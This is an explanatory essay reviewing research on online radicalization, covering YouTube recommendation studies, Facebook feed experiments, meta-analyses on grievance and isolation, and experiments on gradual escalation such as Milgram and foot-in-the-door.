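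In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) asked 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that recorded, from July to December 2020, which videos they watched on YouTube and which ones it recommended. "Extremist" channels included those of white supremacists such as David Duke. "Alternative" channels were milder and presented discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The researchers then counted rabbit holes, adding one condition to the definition at a time.

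| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1 per cent of participants followed such a path to an extremist video. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7 per cent of the views of extremist videos. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came from links outside YouTube, compared with about 41 per cent for other videos.

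The definition may be too strict. If a recommendation leads someone to their first extremist video and they subscribe to the channel, any extremist videos they later watch through YouTube's recommendations don't count as a rabbit hole. YouTube had also changed its recommendations in 2019 to promote fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. By 2020, its recommendations might already have led the most susceptible people to subscribe.

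Data from before the change help with this second problem. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no trend towards more extreme videos within viewing sessions between 2016 and 2019. People who watched far-right videos also visited far-right websites, which suggests they were looking for such material. The data did not include the recommendations people saw, so the study can't rule out that YouTube introduced some viewers to the far right. Together, though, these studies make it unlikely that recommendations were the main route to extremist videos.

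On Facebook, people choose most of the friends, pages and groups whose posts they see, so much of the imbalance exists before any algorithm ranks the posts. The company can still change the mix a lot, as Nyhan and colleagues showed by altering people's feeds.

### Do one-sided feeds change opinions?

Nyhan and colleagues randomly divided 23,377 consenting Facebook users into two groups. For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources far down one group's feeds and left the other group's feeds unchanged. Academics ran the study with employees of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and Meta could not block publication of the results.

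| Share of posts from | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources in between | 25.6% | 35.9% |

People with altered feeds saw fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from sources that had repeatedly spread misinformation, but their politics did not measurably change. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread) on each of eight main measures, including ideological extremity, dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. People with altered feeds were more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they did see.

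The participants were adults who had probably used Facebook for years, and three months of a different feed might not undo their opinions. The researchers also reduced like-minded content because they thought it unethical to increase it. Increasing it might have an effect even if reducing it does not.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in all. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For some participants, two of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched, and for the rest, three did.

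The slanted recommendations affected what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced ones. Most groups' opinions did not change detectably. The clearest exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives became 0.03 points more conservative on a 0-to-1 scale, and moderates whose first video was conservative moved by 0.05 points.

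In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to create a rabbit hole by assigning people a series of minimum-wage videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed equally extreme. Participants' opinions afterwards did not depend on which series they had watched. This experiment extends the Facebook findings by showing that adding slant also has little effect, at least over a session averaging 23 minutes. But the difference between two and three recommendations out of four is modest, and the minimum wage is a much less extreme topic than white nationalism, which is the kind of topic Liu and colleagues avoided for ethical reasons.

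All of these experiments changed what people saw, but none deliberately changed whom they trusted, so they test bubbles much better than echo chambers in Nguyen's sense. Liu and colleagues did check whether slanted recommendations reduced trust in the news media, which is how a bubble might turn into an echo chamber, and found almost no effect among moderates. But watching a few videos about gun control is not comparable to hearing Limbaugh say for years that other sources were dishonest.

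### From viewing to violence

Even if extremist videos change some people's opinions, those people may not become violent, since few people with radical opinions ever do. The experiments can't show whether such videos lead to violence, because the researchers measured only attitudes, choices and clicks.

Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, reviewed research on both opinion and action for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social research. They found 4 experimental and 49 observational studies and judged most of them low quality.

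In the experiments, people who saw material that might radicalize them scored 0.08 standard deviations higher on support for violence than people who did not. This means the average person who saw it would score higher than about 53 per cent of those who did not. The margin of error runs from -0.03 to 0.19, so there may be no effect. The estimate for people with aggressive personalities was similar, at 0.13.

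The observational studies found larger effect sizes. Watching television had practically no correlation with support for violence (0.01), but exposure to radical content online was correlated with it. Wolfowicz and colleagues distinguished passive exposure, where a person encounters the material, from active exposure, where the person engages with it. The table shows the correlations, with margins of error in brackets.

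| | Support for or willingness to use violence | Involvement in violence |
|---|---|---|
| Passive exposure | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) |
| Active exposure | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) |

There is no sign that people who engage with radical material hold much more radical opinions than people who only come across it. Engaging with the material correlates more strongly with violence than coming across it does, but the margins of error overlap so much that the difference could be chance.

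The correlations between exposure to radical material online and involvement in violence are large compared with those for other known risk factors, which is the best evidence for taking the material seriously. But the studies can't show whether the exposure came first. A man who has already decided to join a militant group will probably watch its videos, and someone planning an attack has practical reasons to look for radical material. Young men with poor self-control may also be more likely both to see such material and to become violent, even if the material has no effect on them.

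The experimental effect of 0.08 standard deviations is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.04, roughly a sixth of the observational correlation for passive exposure. Part of the gap could come from the difference between seeing something once and seeing it every day, and the rest from radical people seeking out radical content. The studies don't show how much each contributes.

Asking violent extremists doesn't settle the question either. Wolfowicz and colleagues describe interviews with dozens of imprisoned terrorism offenders, who believed that the media had little effect on their own beliefs but a significant effect on other people's. Most people think the same about themselves, so the offenders' answers are weak evidence that the media had little effect on them.

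### Could the averages hide a small minority?

The main reply to the null results is that radicalization was never expected to happen to the average user. An experiment could find no average effect even if a few people changed dramatically.

Suppose that one Facebook user in 1,000 is susceptible to radicalization, and that cutting like-minded content would make each of them more moderate by two standard deviations, a huge change. About 12 of the roughly 11,700 people with altered feeds would be susceptible, so the group's average would move by only 0.002 standard deviations. The smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect on dislike of the other party, one of their most precise measures, was 0.019, almost ten times larger. They also looked for effects in many subgroups, such as people with more extreme politics or more one-sided feeds, and found none, but they could easily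 have missed an effect confined to 12 people.

A small group of people does most of the extremist viewing on YouTube. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. These people typically watched 16 hours of YouTube a week, counting all videos, while the median participant watched 12 minutes. YouTube is so large that even a tiny share of its users is a lot of people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right content in an average month.

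Chen and colleagues accept much of this reply. They describe their count of rabbit holes as a lower bound and warn that even very rare recommendations could expose many vulnerable people over several years. But most of the accidental exposure they recorded was very brief. Participants who watched an extremist video without subscribing to any extremist channel spent an average of 0.04 minutes (about 2.4 seconds) a week on such videos. Exposure that brief seems unlikely to radicalize anyone unless it leads them to look for more.

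The heavy viewers also seem to have held hostile views before 2020. Many participants had answered questions about women and race in a 2018 survey. Based on those answers, Chen and colleagues' model predicts that people with the lowest score for hostile sexism would spend less than a minute a week on alternative and extremist channels combined, and those with the highest more than seven hours. The heavy viewers' hostility therefore seems more likely to have led them to these channels than to have come from watching them. But some of them may have been watching for years before 2018, while YouTube was still using its older recommendations.

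So the reply shows that the experiments don't rule out a dangerous effect on a few people, but it isn't evidence that the effect exists. The 0.6 per cent is only about seven of the 1,181 people sampled, far too few to show what made them extreme. Researchers would need hundreds of such viewers, with records of what they believed and watched before they first subscribed.

Online platforms could also contribute to violence without changing anyone's opinions. A man who already hates immigrants can find accomplices, instructions or an admiring audience there. Chen and colleagues criticize YouTube mainly for continuing to host extremist channels, which lets the channels' owners make money and helps resentful people gather around them.

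## How much do isolation and grievance matter?

Isolation and grievance are among the most common explanations for why extremist friends or videos affect only a few people. On this view, people who have nobody to talk to, or a wrong to avenge, are the most open to a violent cause. Both words cover several conditions, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

### Loners and closed groups

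A man who has lost touch with his family and eats alone every evening is isolated because he lacks company. A member of an underground cell may never be alone, but she is also isolated because she sees nobody outside the cell, and so nobody who might disagree with her group.

Being a loner and belonging to a closed group should affect people differently. Social control theory, which *Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* discusses, explains violence by a lack of ties that would hold a person back. A loner has few such ties but also has nobody encouraging violence, whereas a closed group encourages its members and cuts the ties that would restrain them.

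Loneliness can also lead people to join closed groups. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018) draws on fieldwork with members of jihadist organizations, including interviews with their families, childhood friends and teachers. Many of the members had started towards violence after events that cut them off from their surroundings, such as a break with their family. The fieldwork doesn't show how many other people broke with their families but didn't join a group.

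### Personal and group grievances

Someone the police have beaten has a personal grievance, while someone who has never had trouble with the police but is angry about how they treat his community has a group grievance.

Relative deprivation, the sense of having less than one deserves, can also be personal or collective. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* describes people who have enough to live on but believe their group deserves more political power, and others who identify with a deprived group they don't belong to. A well-paid engineer in London, for example, could feel deprived on behalf of people in Gaza. This may help explain why income poorly predicts who supports violence. In that review, socioeconomic status had a correlation of only -0.04 with radical attitudes.

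### What the 2021 Campbell review found

The broadest comparison of these factors is a review that Michael Wolfowicz and three colleagues carried out for the Campbell Collaboration. It covered 127 studies, with 206 samples from 20 countries and about 350,000 participants. For each of 101 factors, the team pooled the correlations with three outcomes: radical attitudes (supporting or justifying political violence), radical intentions (being willing to take part in it) and radical behaviour (having taken part in it).

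The table shows the factors most relevant to isolation and grievance, along with three from research on ordinary crime. A dash means the review gives no pooled estimate, and an asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual relative deprivation | 0.11 | 0.14* | – |
| Collective relative deprivation | 0.16 | 0.36 | – |
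| Sense of injustice | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Political grievance | 0.15 | – | – |
| Having experienced discrimination | 0.08 | 0.06 | – |
| Perceiving discrimination | 0.15 | 0.37* | – |
| Few social contacts | 0.16 | – | – |
| Weak attachment to society | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Friends of similar background | 0.31 | – | – |
| Deviant or radical friends | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | – | 0.28 |
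| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |

Grievance and isolation rank lower than their reputation suggests, at least for attitudes. In the earlier invented survey, a correlation of 0.20 meant shares of 60 and 40 per cent, so the 0.16 for collective deprivation would mean 58 and 42. The correlation between having experienced discrimination and holding radical attitudes was weaker still, at 0.09 in studies that looked at the two alone and 0.02 in studies that adjusted for other factors. The adjusted figure is too small to distinguish from zero.

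Factors from research on ordinary crime rank higher. Previous imprisonment had the largest correlation with radical behaviour, at 0.63. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* concludes that some of the factors most central to official risk assessments have relatively small relationships with radicalization.

The crime-related results need some care, however, because some of the studies of behaviour compare terrorists with the general population, and almost any group of offenders would have more previous convictions than the public. A criminal record may help predict who breaks the law without explaining why someone commits terrorism rather than another crime. The figure for prison also comes from only two studies.

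Other high-ranking factors are similar to the outcome itself. For example, "moral neutralization", which means accepting justifications for deviant acts, including violence, had a correlation of 0.32 with radical attitudes. We would expect people who excuse violence in general to be more likely than others to excuse political violence.

Group grievances correlate much more strongly with intentions than with attitudes. Collective deprivation has a correlation of 0.36 with intentions, compared with 0.14 for individual deprivation. This suggests that people are more willing to fight over what happens to their group than over their own disappointments. But part of the difference may come from the survey questions. Moskalenko and McCauley's radicalism scale, for example, asks partly about supporting an organization that defends the group's rights, and people who think their group has been cheated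 of its rights will agree to do more. Most of the samples concerned Muslims or Islamist extremism, and the correlation was 0.37 in those samples but 0.22 in those that examined no specific ideology.

Intentions are not a safe guide to behaviour either. Anger had a correlation of 0.40 with intentions, but its estimated correlation with behaviour was 0.20, with a margin of error from -0.06 to 0.43. Removing one of the three studies behind the behaviour estimate lowered it to 0.08.

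The review's measure of political grievance also covers only opposition to foreign intervention in the Middle East, so 0.15 is not an estimate for political grievance in general. The review included only countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Grievance could matter more where a government kills or imprisons large numbers of people from one group.

Even among democracies, some correlations vary by region. In *Does context matter?*, Wolfowicz used the same data to compare Europe with other democratic countries. Weak attachment to society was less strongly correlated with radical attitudes in Europe, although European governments have focused on social integration in their counter-radicalization work. Unemployment was more strongly correlated with radical behaviour in Europe, and Wolfowicz suggests that job programmes may suit European countries. But this result depends on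 two European studies, both of which compared terrorism offenders with the general population. Several American studies instead compared violent extremists with nonviolent ones, who may also have lost their jobs. The regional difference may therefore be partly due to the different comparison groups.

### Common among radicals, but a poor predictor

Nearly everyone in a violent movement may have a grievance, even though grievance has a low correlation with support for violence. Suppose 50 people in a population of 1,000 support violence, most of the population feels that its group has been wronged, and a few people have a radical friend.

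| | Feels the group has been wronged | Has a radical friend |
|---|---|---|
| People in this position | 800 | 100 |
| Supporters of violence among them | 48 (6%) | 25 (25%) |
| Supporters of violence among everyone else | 2 of 200 (1%) | 25 of 900 (2.8%) |
| Correlation with supporting violence | 0.09 | 0.31 |

In this example, 96 per cent of the supporters feel wronged, while only half have a radical friend. Yet having a radical friend correlates more than three times as strongly with being a supporter, because feeling wronged is so common that it hardly distinguishes supporters from anyone else.

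The grievance may still be important, despite its lower correlation with support for violence. People who feel wronged are six times as likely as others to support violence. If feeling wronged causes this whole difference, removing the grievance would reduce the number of supporters from 50 to about 10. If radical friends likewise cause the whole difference associated with them, removing those friends would leave about 28. A government that wanted to reduce support for violence would then do better to address the grievance, even though the grievance is nearly useless for identifying individual supporters.

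*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* concludes that attitudes and experiences have effect sizes too small for programmes aimed at them to reduce risk much. The correlations can't establish this, because they don't show how common each factor is or whether it causes radicalization, and a programme's effect depends on both.

In a survey by Pretus and colleagues of 535 young Moroccan men in and around Barcelona, personal grievance was only weakly related to willingness to support or take part in violence. About half the men said they were willing to do so for values that jihadist groups promote, such as a borderless caliphate. These men averaged 2.56 on a seven-point scale of personal grievance, and the others averaged 2.28. A randomly chosen man from the willing group would have a higher score than one from the other group only about 59 per cent of the time. The groups differed more in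 collective narcissism, an inflated belief in the greatness of one's group combined with resentment that outsiders fail to recognize it. This again suggests that slights to the group matter more than slights to the person.

It is also unclear whether the grievance or the radicalization came first. Of the 206 samples in the Campbell review, 186 came from studies that questioned people only once. Nine came from studies that followed people over time, but most of these studies left little time between measurements, and they started after radical attitudes had begun to develop.

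### What happens when people are left out

Experiments can show whether exclusion makes people more radical. Wolfowicz and colleagues did not pool such experiments with the surveys, but they mention two by Pfundmair and Wetherell in which exclusion made people more willing to join a radical group and to act violently for it.

Pretus and colleagues combined an exclusion experiment with brain imaging. They invited the men from their Barcelona survey who had expressed willingness to support or take part in violence, and 38 agreed. The researchers first identified each man's "sacred" values, which he would not give up even for better economic conditions for his community. The values included strict Islamic law in Muslim countries and a ban on caricatures of the Prophet Mohammed. The men rated their willingness to fight and die for each value from 1 to 7, averaging 4.69 for sacred values and 3.33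 for nonsacred ones.

Each man then played Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game, for about two minutes. He thought the other three players were young men named Dani, Jose and Javi, but a program controlled them. Half of the participants received the ball only twice in 30 throws, while the other half received it about a third of the time. The excluded men reported a much weaker sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaning than the included men, although general mood did not differ between the groups.

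Afterwards, the men again rated their willingness to fight and die, this time in a brain scanner. The excluded men had become more willing to fight for nonsacred values, compared with those who had been allowed to play. Their willingness to fight for sacred values did not rise in the same way, although it had room to, since the average was more than two points below the top of the scale.

The effect on nonsacred values, relative to sacred ones, was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.38. That is large for two minutes of a computer game, but with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.63. The two experiments by Pfundmair and Wetherell had results in the same direction, but they are not replications of this one because they measured willingness to act for a radical group rather than for particular values.

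The brain images are harder to interpret. In both groups, sacred values produced more activity than nonsacred ones in the left inferior frontal gyrus, an area other researchers have linked to retrieving rules. The gap was smaller among the excluded men, because nonsacred values produced more activity in them than in the other group. Pretus and colleagues conclude that exclusion had made the nonsacred values partly sacred.

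Their other results give this conclusion only mixed support. When the researchers again offered the men economic benefits to give up the six nonsacred values, the excluded men refused the offer for an average of 1.54 values and the others for 1.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Men whose brains responded more similarly to sacred and nonsacred values treated more of the nonsacred values as sacred. But the difference in brain activity did not correlate with the difference in willingness to fight, which is the result most relevant to violence.

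The experiment also did not distinguish personal exclusion from group exclusion. The participants were all Moroccan, and the other players had Spanish names and typical Spanish faces. A participant might have felt personally rejected, or he might have thought that Spaniards were once again leaving out a Moroccan, which would have given him a group grievance as well as a personal one. An experiment in which some of the other players were also Moroccan could help separate these explanations.

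Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker but covers other causes. *Regaining power* found that critics of COVID-19 restrictions who felt more excluded had stronger radical intentions. Most of the critics were not very radical, and the study did not measure their behavior. People who talk about threatening politicians also tend to lose friends, so the critics' views may have led to their exclusion.

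*The abortion divide* compared people whose opinion on abortion was in the minority in their state with people in the majority. Those in the minority felt that their basic social needs were less secure, much as people do when an experimenter leaves them out. But the study could not establish whether they were isolated. An opponent of abortion in a liberal state may have many neighbours who agree with her. She would be excluded from the wider society without being isolated, and her neighbours' support might affect her politics more than the exclusion does.

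Long isolation may affect people differently from a short game of Cyberball. *Motivations for responses to ostracism* describes a theory by the psychologist Kipling Williams, who co-developed the game. In his theory, ostracized people first try to recover what they have lost, for instance by pleasing or attacking others. If these attempts keep failing, they become resigned, depressed and helpless, and may avoid other people or go emotionally numb. Few studies have tested these later reactions, but if Williams is right, someone who has been alone for years might be less likely to join a militant group than someone whose friends dropped him last month.

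### Attackers who act alone

*Bombing Alone*, by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014), examined 119 lone attackers from the United States and Europe, a group that seems to offer the best evidence that isolation leads to violence. Many of the attackers were socially isolated, but not all, and they regularly took part in activities with a wider movement or organization.

Most had also talked to other people, so someone can plan an attack alone and still have people to confide in. In 82 per cent of the cases, others knew about the grievance behind the plot, and in 79 per cent they knew of the person's commitment to an extremist ideology. In 64 per cent, the person had told family or friends that he intended to do something connected with terrorism.

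These figures suggest that relatives and friends are a promising source of warnings, but the figures are probably not exact. The sample included people whom the authorities caught before they attacked, and a plotter who tells his brother is easier to catch than one who tells nobody. Relatives who know what happened may also remember a remark as a clearer warning than it seemed at the time. And as with radical opinions, most warnings could be false alarms.

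### When the group is the only company

McCauley and Moskalenko argue that closed groups are powerful because no other group competes with them. Most people belong to several groups with different moral standards, such as a family, a workplace and a circle of friends. If one group approves of something the others condemn, its members have a reason to doubt that it is right. People who have cut their ties with everyone outside the group hear only that group's standard. McCauley and Moskalenko see the same principle in cults and military training.

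Suppose a woman relies on ten people for advice, five from a militant group and five from elsewhere. The militants say a police station is a legitimate target, and the others say bombing it would be murder. If she stops seeing the outsiders, the share of her advisers who approve of the bombing rises from half to all, even though nobody has given her a new argument and no member of the group has become more extreme.

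This matters most for moral questions. She can test whether a bomb works by setting it off in a field, but she has no similar test for whether planting one is right. She can only think about it and ask people she trusts. The five militants' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems to her, because they have been persuading one another for months.

She also becomes more dependent on the group. If she objected to a plan and the others threw her out, she would lose her whole social life, and perhaps her home and her protection from the police, while a member with outside friends would still have somewhere to go. She may therefore keep quiet even if she privately disagrees, and the others will then take her silence for agreement.

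The results on friendship in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* fit this explanation better than the idea that loneliness itself makes people radical. Radical attitudes correlated at 0.16 with having few social contacts and at 0.31 with having mostly friends of a similar background. Radical behaviour correlated at 0.30 with having deviant or radical friends.

The comparison is less clear than it looks. The figure for similar friends falls to 0.22 without one sample of 114 people, and the figure for behaviour falls to 0.18 without one of the four studies of deviant or radical friends. Also, most people whose friends share their religion or ethnic background are not in a closed group. Friendships with people from other groups had a correlation of only -0.09 with radical attitudes. If similar friends are dangerous because they keep out other opinions, friends from other groups should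 protect people about as strongly as similar friends endanger them.

Peers don't influence everyone in the same way. In experiments by Thomas and colleagues, which the review describes, contact with peers made people more likely to choose radical solutions to a political problem, but this depended on whether they already regarded radical action as legitimate. Peers could also lead people to choose non-radical solutions. A closed group may therefore strongly influence its members' judgement, but whether it leads them to violence depends on what the group and its members already accept.

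## Do small steps lead to extreme acts?

People's past actions may change what they are willing to accept. McCauley and Moskalenko call this the slippery slope. It is also known as incremental commitment, because each small act makes the next, slightly larger one easier to accept. This could explain how someone with ordinary scruples ends up taking part in a killing without ever deciding to become a killer.

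Imagine a student who puts up posters for a militant group. A month later she lets one of its members sleep on her sofa. Then she looks after a bag for him, and later she drives him across town without asking why. By the end of the year she is driving the car in a shooting, which she would have refused to do on the first day. The argument that this could happen to many people runs as follows:

1. Each act is only slightly worse than the one before.
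2. People judge a new act against the last one, not against where they began.
3. After acting, people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done.
4. So people end up committing acts they would have refused at the start.

The argument also works only if someone keeps making requests. The student might never have gone beyond posters if her guest had moved out after a week.

### Plausible steps to a bad conclusion

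An argument can also reach an extreme conclusion in small steps. In a 2002 letter to the American people, Osama bin Laden argued roughly that Americans freely choose their government and pay the taxes that fund its bombing of Muslims. He concluded that they share responsibility for the bombing, that they are therefore not innocent, and that attacks on them are justified. Most readers would reject the conclusion if they read it first, but each claim sounds fairly close to the one before it.

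Small doubts about the steps add up. If each of ten steps is 95 per cent likely to be sound, and the risks are independent, the whole chain has about a 60 per cent chance of being sound (0.95^10). With twenty steps, the chance falls to about 36 per cent. If the risks are not independent, the chance for ten steps could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. It would be 95 per cent if the steps were all sound or all unsound together, for example because they all relied on the same preacher's word.

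Someone who follows such a chain should also remember what she thought at the start. If she was 95 per cent sure that killing taxpayers is wrong, she can't consistently be 60 per cent sure that all ten steps of a proof that it is right are true. She has to lower one of the two figures. She could look for the weak step, which in bin Laden's argument is probably the one that relies on the word "responsibility". The word starts out meaning a small share in a collective decision and ends up meaning that a person deserves to die. But if she compares each claim only with the previous one, she will give up her original conviction without noticing that it was evidence against the argument.

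It is unclear how many militants reason their way to violence like this. If Borum is right that many know little about their ideology, they may adopt the conclusion from people they trust.

### A small favour first

The best-known evidence that one act prepares people for the next comes from Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966), who studied what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. They telephoned women in California and asked whether a team of men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. About 22 per cent agreed when this was the first request, compared with about 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. In a second experiment, about 17 per cent of people who had received no earlier request agreed to have a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn, compared with 76 per cent of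 those who had already accepted a small sign about safe driving.

Signing a petition to keep California beautiful also raised agreement to display the large sign, to nearly 50 per cent, although the petition had nothing to do with driving. The idea that people compare each act with the last one can't easily explain this. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who have done one favour begin to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

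Later results have been much weaker. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, by Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, notes that meta-analyses tend to find small effects and that nobody has since found one as large as Freedman and Fraser's. The paper's direct replication of the original experiment found the effect in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

The effect also depends on who asks, and when. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied whether the larger second request came immediately or two days later, and whether it came from the same person or a different one. A small first request increased agreement except when the same person made the second request immediately. People were then less likely to agree than if they had heard only the large request. A recruiter who raises his demands too quickly may therefore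 put people off.

Even if the effect were always as strong as in 1966, we could infer little from it about extreme acts. Freedman and Fraser's subjects took one small step before the large request, and that request was a nuisance that hardly anyone would consider wrong.

### Milgram's thirty switches

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s involved many more steps and an act that most people do consider wrong. A volunteer gave another man what he believed were electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. In the first published version, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

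McCauley and Moskalenko use the experiment as a model of the slippery slope. A man who has just given a 300-volt shock can hardly explain why 315 volts would be wrong, because the same reason would apply to the shock he just gave. He can keep going as long as he believes the last shock was acceptable.

But Milgram never compared small steps with large ones, so his results can't show how much the small steps contributed. In one variation he kept the thirty switches but let the volunteers choose the level of each shock. Nobody told them to continue, and most did not keep raising the level. All but 2 of 40 stopped at or before the point where the victim protested vehemently.

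When people refused is also evidence against the idea that they compared each shock only with the last. In the first version, all 14 people who refused stopped between 300 volts, when the victim pounded on the wall, and 375 volts. Dominic Packer (2008) examined eight of Milgram's experiments and found that refusals were most common at 150 volts, where in many versions the victim first demanded to be let out. That step was 15 volts, like every other, but people noticed that the situation had changed.

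Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific purpose and believed they were contributing to something worthwhile. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter worked through four scripted prompts, the last of which was a plain order: "You have no other choice, you must go on." In a partial replication that Jerry Burger published in 2009, nobody who heard this order continued. This result is easier to explain if the volunteers thought of themselves as willing helpers than if they were simply obeying authority.

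Both explanations can be partly right. A volunteer who believes in the research has a reason to begin, and the small steps give him few occasions to ask whether the research is worth it. But the explanations predict different results if the experimenter asks for 450 volts at the start, a version Milgram did not run. The slippery-slope account predicts that nearly everyone would refuse. If identification were the whole explanation, people who trusted the experimenter might well agree. For militants, Haslam and Reicher's view implies that belief in the cause matters more than the order of the tasks.

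### Do people come to believe in what they have done?

The claim that people adjust their beliefs to fit their acts comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957). When people act against their own opinion, they feel an unpleasant inconsistency. They can't undo the act, so they may change their opinion instead. According to later versions of the theory, this happens mainly when people feel they acted freely, since someone who acted under orders can blame the orders.

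In a typical experiment, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Researchers tell one group that writing it is voluntary and simply instruct another to write it. A 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, with only ten people in each group, found that students who felt free to refuse moved much further towards the position they had argued for.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated this experiment, with modifications, on 4,898 people, mostly students, in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories the students had to argue for higher tuition fees and were told that a university committee would read their arguments. A third group wrote about other policies the committee might look into. The table gives the averages.

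| | Argued for the policy, free to refuse | Argued for the policy, instructed | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The students who felt freer did not change their opinions more than those who had instructions. Opinions did differ by about half a point on a nine-point scale between students who wrote the essay and those who wrote the neutral one. The students were still firmly against the policy afterwards. The researchers measured their opinions only once, within minutes of the essay.

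It isn't clear that this half-point came from self-justification. The students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than the others, as Festinger's theory predicts. But those who felt worst ended up least favourable to the policy, although they should have had the most to justify. The students who argued for it may just have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments, which would resemble the effect of repetition in like-minded groups.

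Some critics think the experiment did not create a real contrast between choice and instruction. The instructed students rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may also have felt responsible. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* argues that laboratory settings have changed since the early studies. It also reanalyses the data and finds that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer had changed their minds more.

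Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that students who strongly opposed the policy may have both felt less free and been harder to persuade. They also found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though people under instruction had felt even freer. Most of the earlier experiments they list had fewer than 25 people per group, and none had a preregistered plan, meaning one published before data collection. This makes it easy to produce findings that agree with earlier ones, and it makes a result from thousands of people more credible than any of these experiments. Sleegers and colleagues agree, however, that the result doesn't refute the whole theory.

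For militant groups, the result suggests that letting recruits volunteer would not change their beliefs more than giving them orders. But a student who has written three paragraphs about fees has far less to justify than someone who has crippled a stranger. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* covers higher-stakes settings, including military conscription, fraternity hazing and groups whose prophecies failed. These are closer to life in a militant group, though people have seldom been assigned to them at random.

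### Sliding or jumping

Two sets of experiments compared gradual and sudden wrongdoing directly, with opposite results. *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh and colleagues, studied opportunities to cheat that grow gradually. Participants threw away their worksheets and reported their own scores, but a hidden code let the researchers match each worksheet to its reported score. People whose opportunities started small and grew cheated at twice the rate of the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. Welsh and colleagues attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why their usual standards don't apply.

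*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, reports four experiments that suggest, by contrast, that people are more likely to commit severe bribery when they can do it at once than when they must build up to it. Players ran construction companies that bid for contracts. Some could first invite an official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then take him on holiday, which gave them an advantage in all of them. Others could offer the holiday at once, for the same total cost, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. In the first experiment, with 86 students, the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher among players who could offer the holiday at once, according to Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We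 Jump Head First*. For example, if 30 per cent of players in the gradual group had offered the holiday, about 67 per cent of the other group would have done so.

Part of the difference may arise because a player on the gradual route has to accept two bribes rather than one. If each bribe had a 60 per cent chance of being accepted, 60 per cent of players would complete the sudden route but only 36 per cent the gradual one, an odds ratio of 2.7. Small steps make each decision easier but also give people more chances to stop, and either effect could be larger.

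Gradual escalation probably works best when nothing marks the next act as new. A slightly more profitable lie about a test score is still the same kind of lie, whereas a private holiday is plainly different from a banquet. This explanation would also fit the refusals in Milgram's experiments.

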